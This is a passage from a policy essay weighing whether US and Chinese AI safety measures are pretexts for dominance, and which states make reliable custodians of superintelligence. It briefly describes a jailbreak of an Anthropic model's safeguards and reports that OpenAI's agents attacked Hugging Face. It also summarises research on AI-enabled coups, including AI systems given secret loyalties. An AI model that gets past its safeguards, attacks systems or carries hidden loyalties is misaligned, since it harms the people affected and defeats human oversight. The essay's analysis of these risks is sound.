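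The sample is probably biased as well. The Crypto AG operation stayed secret for half a century, and any list of cases will omit pretexts that were never exposed. On the other hand, people remember the Iraq war better than they remember safety rules that worked without scandal. Counting cases is therefore less useful than asking why leaders held back and whether those reasons would apply to superintelligence.

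Many of the restraints on Truman might not apply to the first state with superintelligence. The United States could make only a few bombs a year at first, but a state could run as many copies of a finished AI model as its computers allowed. American planners did not know where to find Soviet atomic plants, whereas superintelligence might be very good at finding targets. A nuclear war would have killed millions of people, but a cyberattack on a rival's data centres might kill few and require no war-weary soldiers.

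Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and destroy its enemy in return, a larger arsenal does not make it much safer. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would likewise add little, so a leader might always have a reason to push further ahead. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) adds that nuclear weapons need human operators, while superintelligence could act by itself.

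Other differences would make domination harder for a state that led in AI. China already has hundreds of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had none during Truman's monopoly. Private companies and universities around the world also understand much of the science behind AI, so that knowledge would be harder to keep secret.

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had frightened people before Baruch spoke and governments began to negotiate. That shared fear helped make international ownership of an entire technology official American policy within a year, although it was not enough to produce an agreement. The first convincing demonstration of superintelligence might come only when one state already has it, and other states would then be negotiating with a government that needed their consent much less.

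## How governments use safety arguments about AI now

No government has a monopoly in AI like the one Truman had in nuclear weapons. But in 2026 the US and Chinese governments both restricted advanced AI or proposed to, and gave danger as a reason. These smaller cases are early evidence of how each government behaves when safety conflicts with money, trade or speed.

### The order against Anthropic's models

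On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had allowed few customers to use Mythos because it was very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. The company had released Fable, a more limited version, to the public that week, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

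Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

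The stated reason was that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald on Lutnick's letter. The letter gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that somebody had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government had not given outsiders enough information to check who was right.

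A ban on Chinese and Russian users would have matched the stated fear more closely than one that also covered Germans and Canadians, but a worldwide ban had some logic because a foreign spy can easily reach an online service through an account in a friendly country. American law may also explain why the ban was based on nationality. An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require licences for new models without a statute. Export control law was one, and it treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as a kind of export. An official who only wanted a dangerous model off the market might have used this law because it was available.

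Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the ban on Mythos, but left the ban on Fable in place, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners included major American companies and government agencies, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration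 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

For a few days, chosen American organisations could use Mythos to find vulnerabilities in their networks while most of their counterparts abroad could not. If the danger was foreign military intelligence, a German electricity company trying to protect its grid was unlikely to pose that danger. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had set back allies' cyber capabilities.

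Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic played a part in the June order. In February the Defense Department had declared the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the order raised questions about the role of this feud, and that allies of the administration denied it had any. The order was also hasty. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

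If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the decision to restrict only Anthropic supports the suspicion that the feud was the real motive. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, so Anthropic was not the only target. The motive remains uncertain. Even if it was the feud, the order would be a different kind of pretext from the one the pretext thesis predicts, because it was used against an American company.

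The episode is weak evidence of a plan to dominate other countries. The government took a leading American product off the market for more than two weeks. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A government that cared only about its lead would have been reluctant to take that risk.

### Early government access to new models

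Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order about the same danger, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order describes all this as voluntary and states that it creates no power to require licences.

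Trump openly stated two aims in the order, writing that the country's cybersecurity effort would enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise lists both protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States the global leader.

These aims conflicted while officials were writing the order, and advantage mostly prevailed. As the Brennan Center recounts, an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation, and David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. The final order kept the 30-day period but made it optional.

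In practice, companies may have had little choice. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public. Sam Altman called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. The article argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also describes the result as involuntary preapproval.

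Their criticism also bears on whether the United States was sincere, though the critics did not intend it to. A truly voluntary system would have required almost no sacrifice from the United States, so it would be weak evidence of sincerity. But if the government was really holding back American models until it had examined them, it was accepting a delay in its own industry for the sake of security, which counts as evidence of sincerity under the tests for a pretext.

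But other countries had no good way to confirm this. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Sharing matters to allies because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. A framework that ended such work would remove one of the few foreign checks on American models.

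The order also covers a narrow range of dangers. It measures a model's hacking ability, but not whether the model might escape its developer's control or help somebody make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. The government worried about foreigners having the capabilities of the most advanced models, but wanted those capabilities for itself. The report describes a memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order, which tells officials to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

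All this suggests that the US government is fairly sincere about protecting the United States and has not claimed to do much more. Under the pretext thesis, the first state would say that it is protecting everyone, but in 2026 American officials usually spoke of national security, meaning the protection of Americans.

### Chips for sale and chips for rent

Controls on AI chips have a longer record, so they are a better test of whether governments keep a rule when it becomes inconvenient. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, saying that China could use them for weapons and for surveillance that violated human rights. Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had already expressed a competitive motive, saying that in such technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

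In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier US export rules. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it reversed the decision, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of a deal over Chinese rare earth magnets. He also said the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 in exchange for 25% of the revenue.

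A chip is just as useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory when the seller pays the government a share of the revenue. If the danger the government cited in April was real, it gave up some protection in exchange for magnets and that revenue. Officials could reply that selling older chips keeps China dependent on American suppliers and slows Huawei's growth, which would help preserve American influence later. That may be good strategy, but the government gave a different reason for the ban.

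In November 2026 the United States restricted the supply of chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips if they are for a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Business Times cited unnamed sources who said that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely lost access to chips rented abroad.

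The rule alone is weak evidence of motive, and how the Commerce Department handles licence applications will reveal more. In one respect, a chip rented in Malaysia is safer than a chip sold to Shanghai, because the data centre's owner can ask what the customer is doing and cut off its access. If the department grants licences to Chinese tenants that accept safety checks, the rule will look like a response to danger. If it refuses them all while still approving sales of the H200 to China, the rule will look more like an effort to hold back competitors. The refusals could still have a security reason if the rented chips were much better than the ones for sale.

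American security agencies have also taken up a commercial complaint. In early September the FBI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the claim groundless, said many AI companies do the same, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", as ABC News reported. Distillation could spread dangerous abilities to models with weaker safeguards, and it also lets competitors copy an expensive product cheaply. A cybersecurity warning is a convenient way to object to both.

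### A promise from the companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but said it was only "a start".

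Unlike a chip ban, the accord applies to American companies. But a company that breaks it faces no penalty, and nothing in Basu's account suggests that anyone has to build more slowly. A sincere government and a self-serving one could both have arranged it easily, so it is little evidence of which kind a government is. A passing reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for something stronger.

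Trump's remark two weeks earlier that "whoever wins AI, wins" counts somewhat against the idea that American security measures are a pretext, because a government looking for a cover story would not normally announce that winning is the point. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, made a more troublesome argument on the same day. He supported guardrails but said that losing the American edge over China would itself be a "national security threat", according to American coverage cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026).

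If falling behind is the danger, anything that keeps the United States ahead counts as a security measure. The tests for a pretext would not identify officials who believe this, because their stated reasons would be their real ones.

### Beijing's accusation

Chinese officials and state media have been the most open in claiming that AI safety is used as a pretext. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by complaining of fearmongering and calling for open and inclusive AI, but it did not directly accuse him of lying. The newspaper Global Times did, in *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), which claims to have found "an ulterior motive - maintaining market dominance".

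The newspaper's best evidence is what the companies did at the time. Amodei published his call for a slowdown the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares. Anthropic had also signed contracts for computing power, including one for $45 billion and another for more than $100 billion over ten years. OpenAI supported a slowdown within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra. A Chinese analyst told the newspaper that the leaders wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers, since established companies could afford audits that newcomers could not. Sacks made much the same accusation from the American right, calling the proposal "regulatory capture".

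The newspaper is right to compare what companies say with what they do, but their actions are ambiguous. A company that expects its rivals to keep going may buy computing power while sincerely asking for a rule that would bind them all, just as a country may build weapons while negotiating to limit them. The newspaper also applies its standard only to Americans. It does not examine whether Chinese developers have slowed down, and it treats their growing popularity as good news, reporting that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. A slowdown that protected leading American companies would hurt those developers, so the accusation also serves Chinese interests.

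Other Chinese critics argued more carefully. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that governance should not become a tool "to lock in existing technological advantages". That objection would apply even to a rule proposed out of sincere concern for safety.

In an interview published on 30 September, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). Xie argued that openness was safer than secrecy, saying "Facts have proven that open source and openness do not create insecurity." Xie pointed out that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to stop them.

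The example shows that an open model can help defenders when they need it, but it doesn't show that open models are safe. Attackers can use the same models and remove the safeguards, as China's own authorities have said.

### China's own controls

On 16 October, about two weeks after Xie's interview appeared, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. It said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's October article *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. The ministry would exempt technology that was already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports.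 Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The timing was awkward because Xie had warned Washington against "enclosure". The draft is much milder than a closed border, but it rests on the principle that a government may keep a technology from foreigners because of what they might do with it. Beijing objects to the same principle in American policy.

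The draft addresses some kinds of misuse better than others. It would not stop a criminal abroad from using a restricted Chinese model through an app. But the developer could watch for abuse and close the account, whereas it could not recall a copy running on someone else's computers. The exemption can therefore be reasonably defended on safety grounds, but commercial interests explain it just as easily, since Chinese companies could keep selling access while keeping the valuable technology at home. In June Washington had blocked access itself, which gave better protection against misuse but cost American companies more.

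The simpler licences that open models would get are harder to justify on safety grounds, because these models are the easiest to misuse and the hardest to withdraw. A ministry concerned mainly with misuse would probably have been strictest about the most capable open models. Open models are also how Chinese companies have won users around the world. But simpler licensing would benefit other countries too, by letting them keep using technology that Beijing could have withheld.

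The draft does not limit what anyone may build inside China, and nobody knows yet whether Beijing will keep it when it becomes a disadvantage. An earlier case gives some reason for doubt, because China and the United States each suspended a measure they had called necessary for security. In October 2025 China announced wide controls on rare earth minerals, which chipmakers need, citing national security. Three weeks later it agreed to suspend them for a year as part of a truce with Trump. For the same period, Washington suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

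Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to its public to follow content rules and, if the service could influence public opinion, to pass a security assessment. A standard published in 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it should not answer. Much of the forbidden content is dangerous or illegal anywhere, but the first category is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes challenges to the political system. "Safety" here includes protecting the Communist Party's hold on power as well as protecting users. The rules don't cover systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public, so a laboratory could build something very dangerous without breaking the rules.

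Chinese authorities addressed larger risks in a separate AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and expanded in September 2025. It warns that AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and that advanced systems might escape human control. It also warns that criminals could adapt open models, which is hard to reconcile with Xie's claim that openness creates no insecurity. The framework is guidance without penalties, and like the White House accord it required little of the government. It is useful as evidence mainly because Chinese officials were describing these dangers to their own industry rather than to an American audience. This makes it less likely that Beijing regards all talk of catastrophic risk as an American invention, even if the Global Times presents it that way.

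### What the excluded countries say

European officials objected to the June order within two days. According to The News International's *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision* (2026), the European Commission said it was examining the practical consequences for European users and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) called the measure an "Americans-only order". The next day Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", a remark that News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) quotes in German.

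Virkkunen had used almost the same words in January 2025, when the Biden administration planned to limit how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The plan exempted 18 close partners but would have limited sales to India, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, but shut Europeans out itself a year later. Both administrations treated most of Europe as a place from which technology might leak to China.

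A Commission spokesperson said the order was another example of why Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). The Commission had been making this argument for years, and European companies that want to sell their own AI gain from it. The order was meant to keep a dangerous ability in few hands, but it could spread that ability if more governments decide they need their own models because Washington can switch off American ones overnight. There would then be more developers to supervise and more participants in any future race.

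Poorer countries more often complain that they never had proper access to AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent and data were most lacking. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told a BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro that July that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. Both leaders were objecting, before Washington withdrew the models in 2026, to the kind of dependence that the withdrawal exposed.

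India is an example of how far this dependence could go. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and use it to build products for banks, hospitals and governments. The June order did not affect Anthropic's older models, but a broader order could interrupt work in dozens of countries that had no part in the dispute. Their governments would have no right to see the evidence or appeal.

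These complaints are better evidence of the effects of American policy than of its motives, since a government sincerely concerned about safety might also treat its allies badly if it were in a hurry. But in June Washington offered its allies neither an explanation they could check nor a place among the first to regain access, although it could easily have done both. Beijing exploits the resentment by offering poorer countries more than Washington does, through WAICO and cheap open models, though it still controls its most important exports.

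### Which measures look sincere

| Measure | Same limits at home? | Does it fit the danger? | Checks or benefits for outsiders? | Did it survive inconvenience? | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order on Anthropic's models | In effect, though it named only foreigners | Partly | No, chosen US organisations came first | It ended after 18 days, with new safeguards | Mixed |
| Executive order and staged releases | Yes, for US developers | For hacking only | No, the tests are classified | Partly, after a cut from 90 days to 30 | Mostly sincere about American security |
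| US chip controls | No | Partly | Very little | No, the government traded some away | Mixed, with advantage the stronger motive |
| White House accord | Yes, but without penalties | Broadly | Perhaps, through outside evaluators | Too early to say | Too cheap to judge |
| China's draft export controls | No | Partly | Yes, easier access to open models | Too early to say | Probably mixed |
| China's rules for public AI services | Yes | They also cover political dissent | No | Yes, since 2023 | Sincere about control at home |

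The reversal on H20 chips comes closest to a pretext. The US government named a danger, then allowed the sales in return for magnets and a share of the revenue, although nothing about the danger had changed. Officials may have changed their minds about how much the chips mattered, though. The staged release of GPT-5.6 is the best American evidence that safety arguments are sincere, because Washington delayed a product that its own industry wanted to sell, even though Chinese companies were only months behind.

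These cases together don't justify great confidence about a government's motives, because they are not independent evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with even odds that Washington is self-serving, and judges each of five measures to be 1.5 times as likely from a self-serving government as from a sincere one. If the measures were independent, the odds would rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. But a small group of officials took most of these decisions under the same pressures, so the five measures may carry no more information than two independent ones. The odds would then be only 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. The same caution applies to judgments about Beijing, where outsiders see even less of how officials reach decisions.

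## Whether some states are less reliable custodians

Supporters of a democratic lead don't have to show that the United States can be trusted with superintelligence, only that China would be worse. To compare them fairly, one needs criteria that apply to any state that might get there first:

- Limits on rulers at home: could courts, a legislature, the press or voters stop a leader who misused the technology?
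- Treaty record: does the state keep agreements that have become inconvenient, and if it stops, does it leave openly or cheat?
- Openness to inspection: can outsiders see enough to catch it breaking a promise?
- Continuity: will the next government honour what this one agreed to?
- Conduct abroad: how has it treated countries too weak to resist it?
- Competence: can it keep its own AI systems under control?

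Competence is essential, because a government that loses control of a superintelligence can't protect anyone, however good its intentions. The other five can partly substitute for one another. A state with weak courts might still reassure foreigners if inspectors could go anywhere they liked.

The states with the strongest domestic limits on government power are not close to building superintelligence. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, combines ratings from thousands of experts into a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places Denmark, Sweden and Norway at the top and China among the lowest, along with North Korea and Myanmar. In practice, the choice of custodian is between the United States, China and arrangements that include one or both of them.

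### Courts, newspapers and police

Democracies have ways to discover and stop abuses that autocracies lack. In 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, which revealed that the agency was secretly collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the programme was illegal, and Congress ended it. This took a long time, and Snowden had to flee the country. But in China no newspaper would have been free to print such documents, and no court could have ruled against the Communist Party.

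China's government also uses AI to control people. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and says China has sold such technology to other autocrats. Anthropic has Chinese competitors, but the UN human rights office, which has none, reported serious human rights violations in Xinjiang in August 2022 and said that the detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups might amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejected the report.

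How a government treats citizens who can't punish it is some of the best evidence available of how it would treat foreigners if superintelligence gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Everyone else would then be roughly where China's citizens are now, living under a government they could not remove. One objection is that a government can be brutal to its own citizens and leave its neighbours alone, and foreigners mostly care about how it acts abroad. This is a good reply to the claim that China must be a military threat because it is an autocracy, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence.

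But foreigners would not get the full benefit of American institutions. The ruling and the law that followed Snowden's leak protected the phone records of people in the United States, while the National Security Agency kept its powers to collect the communications of foreigners abroad.

### A treaty broken in secret

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest historical evidence that a closed state can cheat on a very large scale. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

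In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The secret lasted until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the laboratories, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

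The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, but the CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after President Richard Nixon ordered the military's stocks destroyed. A Senate committee exposed this in 1975, about five years later. The Soviet program was far larger and stayed secret for more than fifteen years, until a defector revealed it.

Secrecy also made the Soviets suspicious of other countries. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a similar programme until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991 and found nothing. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. Regular visits might have made it harder for the Soviets to cheat, and would have removed one of their reasons for cheating, the belief that the Americans were doing the same.

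### What research finds about regime type

Political scientists have found that democracies almost never go to war with each other, which is one of the most reliable patterns in the study of war. They disagree about whether democracy causes it or whether trade, wealth and American alliances do. But democracies have often fought autocracies, and by V-Dem's count 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, so a peace among democracies would leave out most of humanity.

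Autocracies also differ from one another. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012) compares how often different types of regime started international conflicts between 1946 and 1999. Military juntas and dictators who ruled personally started more than democracies. Civilian regimes whose senior figures could punish the leader were about as cautious as democracies. China under Hu Jintao, who shared power with a committee and stepped down after two terms, fitted the cautious type fairly well. Xi Jinping has abolished the presidential term limit and removed many potential rivals, which has moved China towards the more dangerous type.

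The evidence on which states keep their promises is more divided. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that non-democracies and great powers were both more likely to break their alliances. The finding on great powers counts against any first state, since it would be the greatest power. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid, and argued that changes of government make their promises less dependable. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied whether countries kept an agreement not to restrict currency payments. Countries with a strong rule of law complied more, but democracy by itself didn't seem to help.

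None of this research covers anything like an agreement on superintelligence. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. A state could have an excellent record of keeping such treaties and still break one that required it to give up a chance at lasting dominance. The research moderately supports preferring states with strong courts and leaders who can be removed, but it doesn't support trusting a government because it holds elections.

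### Treaties abandoned in public

The American record has a different weakness. The United States seldom cheats on the Soviet scale, but it often leaves.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its enrichment of uranium and accepted inspections in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors reported repeatedly that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, and about a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. In June 2025, two months after talks on a replacement began, American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites. A government deciding whether to give up an AI programme in exchange for American promises would remember this.

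The American exit from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 is easier to defend. The United States accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned, its NATO allies agreed, and it gave the required six months' notice. The treaty would not have protected the United States if Russia did not comply with it. The Paris climate agreement is a clearer example of unreliability without any cheating, since the United States joined under one president, left under the next, rejoined under a third and then left again.

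Open withdrawal is usually less harmful than cheating because it gives others time to respond. With superintelligence, that advantage could disappear, because six months' notice would be of little use to a country that had already dismantled its own programme.

Promises also become less reliable as governments change. Suppose each new government has a 90% chance of keeping what its predecessors agreed to. After five changes of government, the chance that the promise still holds is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An autocracy changes leaders less often, but nobody can stop its leader from changing his mind while in power.

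China has been no better at keeping inconvenient agreements. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, it promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after the handover in 1997. In 2020 it imposed a security law that the authorities used to jail opposition politicians, and the following year Britain declared that China was in continuing breach of the treaty. China also rejected a 2016 ruling against most of its claims in the South China Sea, although it had joined the convention on which the tribunal based the ruling.

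China's conduct abroad looks better than its political system might suggest. It has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The United States has since fought several wars of choice, including the invasion of Iraq, and during the Cold War the CIA helped overthrow elected governments in Iran and Guatemala. But China was fairly weak for much of that time, and its restraint may have come from weakness, as some of Truman's did. It has become more assertive as it has grown stronger, and it threatens to take Taiwan by force. Dozens of countries have chosen to stay allied with the United States, which suggests they fear it less than they fear its rivals.

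### A democracy in decline

The usual case for preferring the United States depends on its institutions remaining strong. Nord and colleagues find that they have weakened quickly. The American score on the liberal democracy index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. The country dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179 in a single year, and it lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. Hungary's government took about four years to do as much damage, Serbia's eight, and India's and Turkey's about ten.

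The worst losses are in the limits on the president, which matter most for restraining a government with superintelligence. V-Dem's measure of how far the legislature constrains the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in over a century. Its experts now think Congress is unlikely to investigate the president for breaking the law. The measure for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84, which is consistent with a federal judge's ruling against the Defense Department in its dispute with Anthropic.

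These scores are expert judgments, and the experts may have become gloomier about democracy in general. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) found much less sign of worldwide decline in objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections. The study came before Trump's second term, however, so it can't show whether the recent American drop is real. American elections have scored well so far, though V-Dem reassesses them only in election years. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, so voters can still punish the party in power, and Congress may become more willing to act. Even at 0.57, the United States scores far above China.

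A country can also remain a democracy until the moment it gets superintelligence and stop being one soon afterwards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They identify three ways in which AI could remove the need to win over soldiers and officials:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The change might look like an ordinary efficiency measure until he gave an illegal order.
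- Somebody who helped to build a system could give it a secret loyalty. If the armed forces then adopted it widely, that person could control them without holding any office.
- A few people at a company or in government could have sole use of the most capable systems for a while, and use them to plan a takeover, find weaknesses in computer networks or design new weapons.

Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having independent experts search the systems for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best models, so that Congress and the courts could use systems as capable as the president's. Most of these safeguards have to be in place early, because a president who already commanded an obedient AI army would have little reason to accept them.

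An autocracy would face some of the same dangers, since a faction could seize the AI from its rulers. Even without a coup, the AI would make an autocracy's existing rulers harder to remove. The danger of a coup is therefore a stronger objection to Americans' confidence in their own political system than to the claim that China's is worse.

### Whether China is racing

Calling China an unfit custodian implies that it is trying to become a custodian. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, disputes that it is. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy built around long-term development. Rendall and colleagues quote him concluding elsewhere that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated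 actors".

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, sets out the evidence. China's main AI strategy, AI+, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's March 2026 five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A state project to build AGI would probably require gathering the country's computing power in one place, which the government has not done. The top economic planning body compares AI with steam engines and electricity.

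Some Americans have stood to gain from warning that China could take the lead in AI. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

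The missing words in Beijing's plans are fairly weak evidence, because a government with a secret project would leave them out too. The scattered computing power is better evidence, because failing to concentrate it would set back a state in a hurry. Other accounts of Chinese policy describe a similar emphasis. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reports that officials care most about wide domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different priorities of Chinese developers to both official policy and constraints on their industry. If a shortage of chips is one of those constraints, more chips could change the priorities.

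This picture may also be going out of date. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists and found weakening confidence that China is uninterested in AGI. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a private investor meeting in May that he was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese companies take both AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford* (Zhou, 2026) reports an academic's warning that falling behind could weaken China's position over Taiwan.

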